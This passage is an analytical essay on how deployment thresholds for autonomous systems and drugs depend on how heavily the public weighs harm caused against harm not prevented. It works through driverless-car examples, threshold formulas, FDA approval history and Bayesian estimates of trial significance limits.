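# Setting deployment thresholds for autonomous systems when the public weighs errors asymmetrically

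## The two ways a decision to deploy can go wrong

A deployment threshold is the level of safety, or of evidence for safety, that a system must reach before people may use it. Government agencies set thresholds for drugs and driverless cars, while the companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level available) have largely written their own. A threshold that is too low lets harmful systems through, and one that is too high keeps useful systems out. People can die from either mistake, but the two rarely get the same attention. Much of the argument over how safe a machine should be is about how much more weight to give a death it causes than a death it would have prevented.

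Suppose that on a fixed set of trips, human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year and driverless cars would cause 60. A computer does not drink or fall asleep, but it may misread a construction site that any human driver would have understood, so some of the 60 would have survived with a person at the wheel. If 20 of them would have died either way, driverless cars save 80 people and kill 40 others, for a net gain of 40 lives a year.

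An autonomous system here means one that carries out a whole task, within stated limits, without a person checking each decision. Cars are usually classified on a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. According to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, a Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while a human driver must keep watching, whereas a Level 4 car drives itself, but only in the places and conditions its makers have specified. This definition of autonomy also covers a medical program that prescribes without a doctor, or an AI agent that changes a company's records on its own.

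### Victims with and without a link to the decision

Mistaken release means allowing a system that turns out to do more harm than good. Mistaken withholding means keeping back a system that would have done more good than harm, as a ban on the cars in the example would. Statisticians would usually call mistaken release a Type I error (a false positive) and mistaken withholding a Type II error (a false negative). The plain names are safer because writers number the errors differently. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014) calls mistaken withholding Type I and mistaken release Type II.

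Each of the 60 people the machines kill leaves behind a wreck, a vehicle log and a family who can sue. This is visible error, meaning harm that has an identifiable victim and that investigators can trace to a particular act of the machine. The 80 people the machines save get home and never learn of it. If the regulator bans the cars, those 80 die in ordinary crashes. A statistician can say how many of the year's 100 road deaths the machines would have prevented, but nobody can tell which ones. The harm of withholding the cars therefore has real victims, but none of them can be linked to the decision.

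Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, gives an example of this contrast in which no machine injured anyone. In December 2025, a fire at a power substation knocked out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark intersections. None crashed and nobody was hurt. Local news covered the stalled cars, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers.

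Long before robotaxis existed, critics of drug regulation described the consequences of each error for officials. When an official approves a harmful drug, the victims appear in the press, but people who die because a good drug was not approved go unnoticed, in what FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls an "invisible graveyard". *Slow approval of self-driving cars is costing lives*, a column from the free-market think tank R Street, applies the same reasoning to cars. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by opponents of the US Food and Drug Administration, adds that mistaken release tends to correct itself because injuries lead to complaints and lawsuits, while mistaken withholding does not because it produces no event that anyone would investigate. If that is right, it is a reason to guard more against withholding than the number of deaths alone would suggest. But the correction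 depends on someone tracing the harm, which is easier with a car crash than with a drug that slightly raises the rate of a common disease.

For some AI systems, however, the harm from too much caution is easier to see than the harm from a wrong action. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) considers software agents that can either act or stop and ask. Stopping delays the user immediately. A wrongly deleted record or a mistaken regulatory filing harms several parties later, and few of them will connect the harm with the agent's action. A company that watches its ordinary product metrics will then be too ready to release the agent. People pay more attention to harms they can trace easily, so the asymmetry in attention need not favor caution.

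### A rule for uncertain cases

Let p be the probability that the system is better than the arrangement it would replace. If it is better, releasing it brings a benefit B. If it is worse, releasing it brings a loss L. Withholding leaves everything as it was. The expected gain from release is then

pB − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero when

p > L / (L + B).

Pauker and Kassirer worked out this formula in 1975 for doctors who must decide on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis and have no further test available. Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), covers the case where a test is available. It derives a lower threshold, below which the doctor should withhold treatment, and a higher one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the original single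 threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient. This is the same expression once top and bottom are multiplied by H. They also add a "relative value of harm", which multiplies the harm term for a patient who minds being hurt by the treatment more than being hurt by the disease.

That number has a counterpart for machines. The error weight, w, is the number of deaths under the old arrangement that someone treats as equal to one death caused by the machine. Applied to the loss from a mistaken release, it gives

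p > wL / (wL + B).

| Error weight w | Required p when L = B | Required p when L = 20 and B = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

If the possible gain and loss are equal and carry equal weight, a system should be deployed when it is more likely than not to be better. If the weights stay equal but the possible gain is twice the possible loss, any chance above one in three is enough. Few regulators would say this in public, and one possible explanation is that they give losses a weight well above 1.

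The rule treats release as a single, final choice, but often it is not, and then uncertainty can count in a new system's favor. Viscusi and Zeckhauser compare two treatments over two periods. One is known to work half the time. The other has the same expected success rate, but its true rate is unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A patient who stays with the known treatment can expect one healthy period out of two. A patient who tries the uncertain one, keeps it if it works and switches if it fails can expect about 1.08. The gain comes entirely from being able to switch. This is the main argument for staged release, in which deployment widens in steps and each step depends on the results of the one before. The argument is much weaker when one failure could be catastrophic or when nobody can recall the system, as with a model whose files anyone can download.

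### A rule for known rates

Now suppose that the regulator knows both rates, as in the opening example. Write h for the human baseline, the rate of harm when people do the same task under comparable conditions, and m for the machine's rate. Someone who counts each machine-caused death w times will release the system only if wm is less than h, that is, if

m < h / w.

At w = 1, the cars pass the test easily because they would cause 60 deaths a year and human drivers cause 100. They stop passing at about w = 1.67. At w = 4, their 60 deaths count as 240, so they stay off the road and 40 more people die each year than if they were deployed. To pass, they would have to cause fewer than 25 deaths a year. If the developer halves their deaths to 30, they still fail, and the ban now leads to 70 additional deaths a year. The loss of life from the ban therefore grows as the cars improve, until they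 are safe enough to pass.

The weight w applies to different deaths in the two rules, which are easy to confuse. In the rule for uncertain cases, it multiplies only the loss from releasing a system that proves worse than people, so a system that is certain to be better passes at any w. In the rule for known rates, it multiplies every death the machine causes, even if the machine saves lives overall. Suppose a system will cause either 60 or 140 deaths a year, against a human baseline of 100, so that L and B are both 40. With w = 1.5 on the loss alone, the regulator needs to be 60 percent sure of the lower figure. With w = 1.5 on every machine-caused death, it needs to be 92 percent sure, and above w = 1.67 the system fails even if the lower figure is certain. A person who asks for "extra caution with machines" may mean either rule.

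Viscusi and Zeckhauser apply a weight, w, to deaths caused. In their model, a patient survives with probability s without a drug. The drug raises that probability by i through its effect on the disease and lowers it by r through its side effects, so the value of taking it is s + i − rw. A patient with w = 1.5 would only just accept a 10 percent risk of being killed for a 15 percent chance of being saved. In this model, r covers only patients who would otherwise have lived. Applying the same rule to cars would mean weighting the 40 extra victims but not the 20 who would have died anyway, and the cars would then be acceptable for values of w up to 2. But nobody can tell the 40 from the 20, so a workable rule has to weight all 60.

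The two economists set w at 1, arguing that a person who thinks it over should want whatever gives the best chance of staying alive. This argument is hard to answer for patients choosing their own treatment, but it is less decisive for traffic. If the 40 extra victims were mostly pedestrians and the 80 survivors mostly passengers, the cars would lower the average risk while raising the risk for people who had not chosen to ride in them. That is a reason to set w above 1, though it does not determine how far above.

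Others object to h itself. *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (Conner, 2026) compares about 40,000 American road deaths a year with almost none among airline passengers, and attributes the gap to what leaders decide is "safe enough". On that view, matching human drivers is too low a goal. That may well be true for engineers, but a release test has to compare the system with what would actually happen without it, and people whom a ban keeps out of driverless cars will mostly drive instead, not fly. A lower h would be right only if slower roads or better public transport were a real alternative. Frontier models often have no human baseline at all, since no person does the same range of work, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) measures misuse risk by the expected harm that a model adds to a world without AI.

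### Safety, evidence and weighting

The complaint that a system "has not been shown to be safe enough" mixes three questions: how safe the system is, how sure we are of that, and how the two errors should be weighed against each other. A machine that kills too many people needs better engineering, and one with a short record needs more testing. Neither will settle a dispute over w. At w = 4 the comparison is 60 against 25, and another billion miles of driving would only confirm it.

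The same measured level of safety can rest on weak or strong evidence. Suppose the cars have covered a tenth of the year's trips and caused 6 deaths where people would have caused 10. That is the same ratio as 60 to 100 over the full year. But if the cars were no safer than people, chance alone would produce 6 deaths or fewer in a tenth of the trips about 13 percent of the time, and 60 or fewer over the full year less than one time in ten thousand.

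Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the same exercise for AI models, where testers send a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Kaur supposes a regulator who starts with even odds and regards an unsafe deployment as 100 times as bad as a needless delay, so the evidence must shift the odds by a factor of 100. If the feared harm rate is 1 percent and the acceptable rate is half that, this takes 915 prompts with no harmful answers. It takes 9,204 for a feared rate of 0.1 percent and 92,097 for 0.01 percent. Even with the same weighting, how much a test with no harmful answers proves depends on how rare the feared harm is. Kaur's figures also assume that the prompts are independent and resemble real use, which is generous to most existing tests.

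A standard of evidence can imply a weighting of errors without stating it. Drug trials conventionally allow a 5 percent chance of approving a drug that does not work. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, asks what weighting of errors would justify that number. Suppose a false approval counts K times as much as a false rejection. For a drug right at the border between useless and useful, the test approves 5 percent of the time and rejects 95 percent, so the two worst-case losses balance when 0.05K = 0.95, and K is 19. For a 1 percent test, K is 99. Nobody chose 19 after thinking about patients, and the calculation ignores the size of each mistake. Using a different criterion that accounts for size, Tetenov finds that the 5 percent convention corresponds to a factor of 102.

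Analysts can also add weight unintentionally by choosing a pessimistic value for each uncertain input. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite work on the US Environmental Protection Agency in which multiplying several such values together gave a risk estimate beyond the 99th percentile of the actual distribution. A regulator who then applies an error weight to that estimate has adjusted for caution twice.

Philosophers have long disputed whether experts can keep the weighting out of their findings. According to the argument from inductive risk, which Rudner developed, a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that decision is a value judgment about how bad it would be to be wrong. Henschen (2021) defends two replies in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* Jeffrey's reply is that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept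 or reject them, and Levi's is that the argument confuses what to believe with what to do. Regulators cannot rely on Jeffrey's reply, because they must either grant or refuse a license. But they can ask the testers for p and apply w themselves, in the open, so that others can challenge it.

A developer would normally present them with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and defines its aim as showing that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context. The evidence can establish the rate and how certain it is, but judging the system "acceptably" safe also requires a choice of w.

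## Drug approval and the dispute over the cost of caution

Since 1938, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to balance the risk of mistakenly releasing a drug against the risk of mistakenly withholding one. Economists and doctors have argued since the early 1970s that the agency guards too heavily against mistaken release and that patients die waiting as a result. Their claim that delay causes deaths is better supported than their estimates of how many.

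### How proof before sale became the rule

In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, without testing it for safety, and more than 100 Americans died. The next year Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But according to FDA's *Promoting Safe and Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, an application took effect automatically if the agency did not act within 60 days. Companies could also hand out unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision.

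Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and later in more than 40 countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. A company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge of the application, withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage, and news of the birth defects arrived before she had decided. Still, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 account of the dispute over drug regulation, reports that about 20,000 Americans had received "experimental" thalidomide from their doctors. Of these, 624 were reportedly pregnant, and women who took it early in pregnancy had ten deformed babies.

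The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 ended automatic approval and required the FDA's permission before human trials. They also required companies to prove efficacy, meaning that a drug does what its maker claims, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA took the plural to mean at least two trials. The efficacy requirement had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety. Two drug researchers quoted by the libertarian Cato Institute (2024) believe that the new rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. However, the controls on experimental use directly addressed how it had reached those 20,000 patients.

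The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages of paperwork for a new drug in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anesthetic in 1968. The FDA's average review time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 30 months in 1967.

### What Peltzman counted

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, a Chicago-school economist, estimated how much the amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs built on a molecule never sold before, and modeled the number introduced each year as a response to growth in the demand for drugs. The model fitted the years before 1962 well. For the years after, it predicted 41 new entities a year, compared with an earlier average of 40, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page by opponents of the agency. The actual average for 1963 to 1970 was about 16.

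Peltzman then asked whether the law had at least saved people from buying useless drugs. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug should have dropped over its first four years as doctors learned the truth. He found little drop and concluded that there had been little waste. He estimated that having fewer ineffective drugs saved about $100 million a year, while having fewer new drugs and less information about them cost $300 million to $400 million, and weaker competition cost another $50 million. He was much more tentative about safety, but thought the amendments had so far neither prevented a great deal of harm nor held back any extraordinary advance.

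FDA officials told Senate hearings the same year that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about level for 22 years. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier decline by modeling demand, and he found that the relationship between demand and new drugs changed with the law. He replied that the agency's list of important drugs was subjective and that an unpublished version of it showed a significant fall. Neither side could rule out other causes. Britain, which had no such law, also got fewer new drugs for its research spending in the 1960s, although the American decline was steeper.

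The most damaging objection is to Peltzman's use of sales to measure a drug's worth. A doctor who sees a few dozen patients with a condition often cannot tell a weak drug from a useless one, because many of the patients would have recovered anyway. A useless drug can therefore keep selling for years, and there is some evidence that this happened. The 1962 law also covered drugs already on sale, and by 1984 the FDA had finished reviewing 3,443 such products and judged 1,051 of them ineffective. Some of the 1,051 may have worked, since "ineffective" could mean only that nobody had produced good evidence, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with Peltzman's finding of little waste.

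### The drug lag and a death count

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, avoided relying on the model by comparing the United States with Britain, which had similar medical standards and looser rules. Between 1962 and 1971, 98 drugs became available in only one of the two countries, 77 of them in Britain. His *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?* extended the comparison to March 1979 in nine areas of medicine. Three to four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many arrived first in Britain as in the United States. The United States was the 51st country to approve rifampin, an important tuberculosis drug.

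In 1973 the FDA's witness told the Senate that Americans lacked no significant drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this phrase came close to meaning a drug the FDA had approved. In 1974 Richard Crout, the head of the agency's drug bureau, took the statement back. He agreed that some drugs sold abroad would be an improvement and called any lag in important drugs an "inevitable result" of the standards in the law.

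The dispute then moved to how many people had died. Wardell's main example was practolol, one of the beta blockers, which slow the heart. He estimated that giving it to heart attack patients could save at least 10,000 Americans a year. Defenders of the FDA cited the same drug as an example of the harm caution had prevented, because long-term use had damaged some British patients' eyes and abdominal lining. Wardell replied that patients at high risk of dying would accept that danger.

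A column in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, puts the deaths from the beta-blocker delay as high as 100,000. It relies on the FDA's statement in 1981, when it approved the first such drug for heart attack survivors, that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. At that rate, 100,000 deaths implies a delay of about six years. But the large Norwegian trial of the drug, timolol, was published only in April 1981, and the FDA approved it later that year. Wardell thought that earlier European trials had already proved the benefit of beta blockers. If he was right, the count should cover years of deaths rather than only the months between the Norwegian trial's publication and approval.

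Streptokinase, which dissolves blood clots, gives a cleaner calculation. The FDA approved it as an intravenous treatment for heart attacks in November 1987, two years after the application. CEI's *Deadly Overcaution*, written around 1990 for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, starts from about 700,000 Americans who reached a hospital with a heart attack each year. Nine percent of them died there, and streptokinase had cut such deaths by 18 percent. Over two years that gives

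700,000 × 0.09 × 0.18 × 2 ≈ 22,700,

which the article rounds down to 22,000.

The calculation assumes that every patient would have received the drug. The 18 percent matches the result of an Italian trial that enrolled only patients who arrived within 12 hours of their first symptoms, and many arrive later. CEI answers a similar objection, that doctors take up new drugs slowly, by pointing out that a delay in approval pushes back the whole process. If doctors end up treating a third of patients, a two-year delay means losing two years of treatment at that level, or about 7,000 lives. That answer works if doctors wait for approval before using a drug. But the Italian result came out in February 1986, three months into the two years, and streptokinase was already on sale for injection directly into the arteries of the heart. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses,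 so some could have acted on the trial without waiting. The delay could plausibly have caused several thousand deaths, and 22,000 is close to the most it could have caused.

### Blame or reputation

The usual explanation for this caution is that officials fear blame. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that Congress had held too many hearings criticizing approvals to count, but that he could not find one that had investigated a failure to approve. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds a story from Henry Miller, who led the review of genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to approve it after four months. His supervisor accepted the evidence but would not sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

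Writers have used several names for the people this leaves out. Seidman contrasted "visible" victims with unidentifiable ones in 1977, and the economist Walter Williams titled a 2010 column "Invisible Victims", as Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 3493* (2021) records. The phrase "invisible graveyard" dates back at least to the FEE column, which the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in August 2015.

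Fear of blame explains a general tilt toward delay, but it explains the exceptions less well. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972, largely because of one reviewer who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already. After managers moved him, approvals resumed, although Congress was as hostile as before. In 1974 eleven FDA scientists complained that their superiors harassed them when they questioned a drug and backed them when they recommended one. In 1970 the agency released the Parkinson's drug L-dopa early, with a five-year program to monitor patients, after members of Congress with the disease pressed for its release.

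The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers a rival account in *Reputation and Power* (2010). Doctors, patients and insurers cannot test a new drug themselves, and they know its maker wants to sell it, so they rely on the FDA's reputation for refusing bad drugs. Each approval risks some of that reputation, because officials are still learning about the drug and a public reversal would damage the agency's standing. Officials therefore wait while more evidence is likely to change their minds, but they wait less when an audience whose opinion matters to them is losing patience. Carpenter had found in earlier work that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when they treated diseases with more press coverage and wealthier patient groups.

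The two accounts agree on much of how officials behave but disagree about the value of that behavior. Patients gain nothing from a delay that only protects officials' careers, but if the delay also keeps approvals credible, patients are partly compensated because they can rely on the agency's judgment of a new drug. Carpenter's theory doesn't justify every delay, however, because an agency that cares about its reputation has little reason to hurry for patients whom nobody represents.

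### Faster approval and its costs

During the AIDS epidemic, patients waiting for drugs gained a public voice. In October 1988 activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters, which CEI describes as the first time a crowd of the agency's victims had confronted it. The FDA had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 107 days, and it now let more patients take promising drugs that were still in trials. The agency acted once the victims of delay were visible, which fits both the blame account and Carpenter's.

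In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate, such as a laboratory measurement, that is likely to predict a real benefit, if it promises a later trial to confirm that benefit. This is a form of staged release, and it depends on the later trial. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, these follow-up studies are "notoriously challenging". Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they may receive a placebo. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

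Congress also passed the first user-fee law in 1992. Companies pay the FDA for each application, and the agency uses the money to hire reviewers and commits to deadlines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a business lobby's case for renewing the law, reports that reviews took more than 29 months on average in 1992. The median is now 12 months for a standard application and 8 for a priority one. About 70 percent of new drugs used to appear abroad first, and about the same share now appear first in the United States. Extra staff should not have helped so much if fear of blame had been the main cause of slow reviews, so a good part of the delay seems to have been applications waiting for a reviewer.

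In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, the Chicago economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated the value of the faster reviews. Companies gained $11 billion to $13 billion and consumers $5 billion to $19 billion. Earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of about 56,000 life-years, a figure they called an extreme upper bound.

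Vioxx makes that upper bound look less extreme. The FDA approved this Merck painkiller in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among its users than among people taking an older painkiller, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as with a placebo. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues compared heart disease among users of different painkillers in a large health plan. They multiplied the extra risk by national sales and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease. If only a quarter of the lower number died, and each lost just three years, Vioxx alone led to the loss of 66,000 life-years. The FDA might well have approved it after a slower review too, so not all of that loss can be attributed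 to the faster review.

Releasing Vioxx was also a mistake whose harm was hard to see, because nobody could tell which heart attacks the drug had caused, and it stayed on sale for five years.

In 2008, Carpenter and two medical researchers looked more directly for harm from fast approval. They found that drugs approved in the last two months before a user-fee deadline were several times as likely as others to leave the market later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems with drugs approved just before a deadline. The harm they describe comes from officials cutting a decision short, so the findings do not imply that a review is dangerous when it is quick because enough people work on it.

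### Rare diseases and the $10 trillion estimate

The FDA has been approving drugs on less evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the agency most often approved new drugs on the basis of one study, years before it made a single trial its default in 2026. Critics still accuse it of withholding treatments, most bitterly when a disease is rare and a second trial may be impossible.

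Rangan (2026), in *Changing What We Ask Of The FDA*, published by a free-market think tank, compares two cases. Ebvallo treats a post-transplant cancer that affects about 500 Americans a year and usually kills within months. European regulators had approved it, and FDA reviewers reportedly recommended approval, but the agency rejected it because of "deficient clinical data". Elevidys, a $3.2 million gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys, was already on sale when an FDA official moved to suspend it in July 2025 after several patients died. On a walking test, treated patients had gained a fraction of a second over those on placebo. The company and patient groups campaigned against the suspension, and the official left the agency for a time.

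The blame theory does not easily explain the Elevidys case, in which the official was attacked for being too cautious even though there were identifiable deaths and the benefit was small. When a disease has a few thousand patients whose families know one another, the people who would lose a treatment are as visible as those it has harmed. Cover (2026), in *The FDA keeps breaking its word to dying patients*, accuses the agency of stalling treatments for rare diseases by breaking its commitments. One example is uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease. The company says the FDA first accepted a comparison with untreated patients outside the trial and then changed its mind. The Fulcrum's *How Changes at the FDA Could Reshape Drug Approval and Safety* (2026) reports the opposite worry, that political interference is lowering the agency's standards.

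In *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, published in June 2026, Philipson (2026) made the much larger claim that cutting one year from the approval process would be worth about $10 trillion. He argues that most of the decade-long process is spent proving the effectiveness of products that have already passed their safety tests. He multiplies US sales of drugs and medical devices, about $676 billion in 2024, by 15 because, he writes, economic studies suggest that patients value medical products at about 15 times their price. The result is $10.1 trillion.

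That calculation equates the harm of a year's delay with that of a year without any medical products. But if every drug arrived a year sooner, so would its replacement, and patients would gain only the difference between the new treatment and the old one, which is usually much less than the new treatment's whole value. The multiple of 15 also describes products that mostly had to prove that they work. It would be lower for a group that included failures that shorter trials had missed.

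Philipson gives a range of $10 trillion to $49 trillion for one to six years, while The Daily Signal's *The Trump Administration’s Best Healthcare Idea Isn’t the One Getting Attention* (2026) reports $4 trillion to $61 trillion from the same study. Unleash Prosperity Now, the advocacy arm of a free-market group, published the study. Unleash Prosperity's *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026) lists Philipson as a senior fellow and names no other funder. The group has since credited the study with helping to bring about a faster-approval policy that the FDA announced three weeks after the study appeared.

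### What the required trials are worth

In the 1960s and 1970s, American patients got important drugs years after British patients did, and some of those drugs prevented deaths. User fees later shortened reviews while the law still required proof of efficacy. Those points are settled. The number of deaths the delays caused is still an open question, because every count depends on the date chosen for when the drug was known to work and on how many doctors would have used it. It is also unclear how much of the fall in new drugs came from the 1962 law.

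The research is the hardest item to value. Most estimates of delay count a trial only as waiting time, but doctors also learn from it which drugs to use. Companies have strong reasons to skip trials. Reaching the market four months early can bring a company hundreds of millions of dollars in extra profit, according to Duke Today's *In Drug Development, Speed Matters* (2026). CEI would let doctors prescribe drugs the FDA has not approved, with a clear warning, and Rangan would drop the efficacy requirement for patients who pay privately or through private insurance. Under either plan, a company could sell a drug first and might never run the trial. Both plans depend on doctors and insurers demanding good evidence anyway, which they did not do reliably before 1962.

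Wardell listed drugs for irregular heartbeat among the treatments that Americans were getting too late. The FDA later approved two, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular beats. In a subsequent government-funded trial of heart attack survivors, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The approval rules had not required that trial, so its results support testing for survival more than they support the rules as they stood.

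He also complained that in 1969 the FDA had blocked a company's study of whether aspirin prevents second heart attacks. He expected a later government trial to confirm that it does. In that trial, reported in 1980, 10.8 percent of the aspirin patients died, compared with 9.7 percent of those on placebo. A much larger trial in 1988 showed that aspirin saves lives when patients take it soon after a heart attack begins. Every pharmacy already sold aspirin in 1969, so the FDA's caution delayed only the research.

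## Calculating an approval threshold for drugs

Critics and defenders of the FDA argued over how many people had died because of delayed approvals, but agreeing on a number would not have settled how strong the evidence for a new drug should be. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) tried to calculate the right standard of evidence separately for each disease. They concluded that the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer drugs.

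The standard limits false positives. A trial gives the drug to one group of patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to another, and even a useless drug will sometimes do better by chance. By convention, a result counts in the drug's favor only if a useless drug would do at least that well no more than 2.5 percent of the time. People often call this a 5 percent limit because they also count the cases in which the drug does worse by the same margin. The limit is normally the same for a mild illness as for a fatal one.

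### What goes into the calculation

The method, Bayesian decision analysis, extends the threshold formula for uncertain cases to a regulator who can also choose the size of the trial. Let p be the prior probability that the drug works, meaning the probability before the trial. N people have the disease, and each arm of the trial has n patients. A useless drug passes with probability α, and a working drug fails with probability β. A useless drug does harm c₁ to each person who takes it, and each patient who goes without a working drug loses c₂. The expected harm is

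(1 − p)(αN + n)c₁ + p(β + γn)Nc₂.

The first term covers a useless drug, which harms the n trial patients who take it and then, if it passes, everyone else. The second covers a working drug. All N patients go without it if it fails the trial, and they wait for it while the trial runs. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ, the harm from that wait, at 0.00004 for each patient added to an arm, so the wait for a trial with 1,000 patients per arm does 4 percent as much harm as rejecting the drug.

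They set p at 50 percent and calculated the two harms from a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010, which rated conditions from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). For each disease, they added the number of deaths that year to the years of health lost to disability, then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gives 0.07, which they used as c₁ for every drug.

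For a trial of a given size, expected harm is lowest if the regulator approves the drug when its lead over placebo, measured in standard errors, is greater than

d/2 − (1/d) ln[pc₂ / ((1 − p)c₁)],

where d is the average lead of a drug that works. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a working drug improves the outcome by an eighth of the standard deviation among patients, which makes d equal to √(n/128). With even odds and equal harms the logarithm is zero, and the bar sits halfway between no lead and the expected one. A deadlier disease lowers the bar. A larger trial usually raises it, because working and useless drugs become easier to tell apart. The last step is to find the n at which total expected harm, including the harm of waiting, is lowest.

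| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best number of patients per arm | Best limit on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Leukemia | 0.21 | 1,724 | 6.4% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

In the working paper, the best limit is above 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for the other five. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges instead of single figures: 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

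The usual 2.5 percent limit is too lenient for prostate cancer only if the trial also doubles in size. A conventional trial needs 1,345 patients per arm to detect this size of benefit 90 percent of the time, and for 22 of the 25 diseases the best trial is larger than that. If a company tested a prostate cancer drug on only 1,150 patients per arm, enough to detect the benefit 85 percent of the time, the same formula would give a limit of about 5 percent.

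### Pancreatic cancer in round numbers

Suppose 20,000 people have the disease. Approving a useless drug would harm each of them by 0.07, and rejecting a working drug would harm each of them by 0.7, where 1 is one patient's complete loss of health. The drug has a 50% chance of working, and the trial has 1,000 patients per arm. Excluding harm during the trial, the expected harm is 700α + 7,000β, where α is the probability of approving the drug if it is useless and β is the probability of rejecting it if it works.

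| Limit on false positives (α) | Working drugs rejected (β) | Harm from useless drugs | Harm from rejected drugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20% | 20 | 1,410 | 1,430 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 70 | 460 | 530 |
| 28% | 1.3% | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| 50% | 0.3% | 350 | 20 | 370 |

At the usual limit, the trial rejects one in five working drugs, and each of those rejections does ten times as much harm as approving a useless drug. Loosening the limit to 28 percent prevents most of that harm. Beyond 28 percent, hardly any working drugs are still rejected, and the harm from approving useless ones keeps growing.

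If the two harms were equal, the best limit would fall from 28 percent to 8 percent. If the drug had only a one in four chance of working, the best limit would be 17 percent. With 2,400 patients per arm, the best limit would be 5 percent, because a trial that large rarely misses a working drug even under a strict limit. Much of the leniency toward pancreatic cancer drugs therefore comes from keeping the trial small so that patients get a working drug sooner.

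The formula can also be used to find the error weight implied by an existing limit. With 1,150 patients per arm and even odds that the drug works, 2.5 percent is the best limit if approving a useless drug is about four times as bad as rejecting a working one. By the burden-of-disease figures, approving a useless drug for pancreatic cancer is only about a tenth as bad as rejecting a working one. A regulator who applies the usual 2.5 percent limit to pancreatic cancer drugs is therefore acting as if harm from a drug counted about 40 times as much as the same harm from the disease, which is an error weight of 40. For prostate cancer, the error weight is about 3.

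### How firm the numbers are

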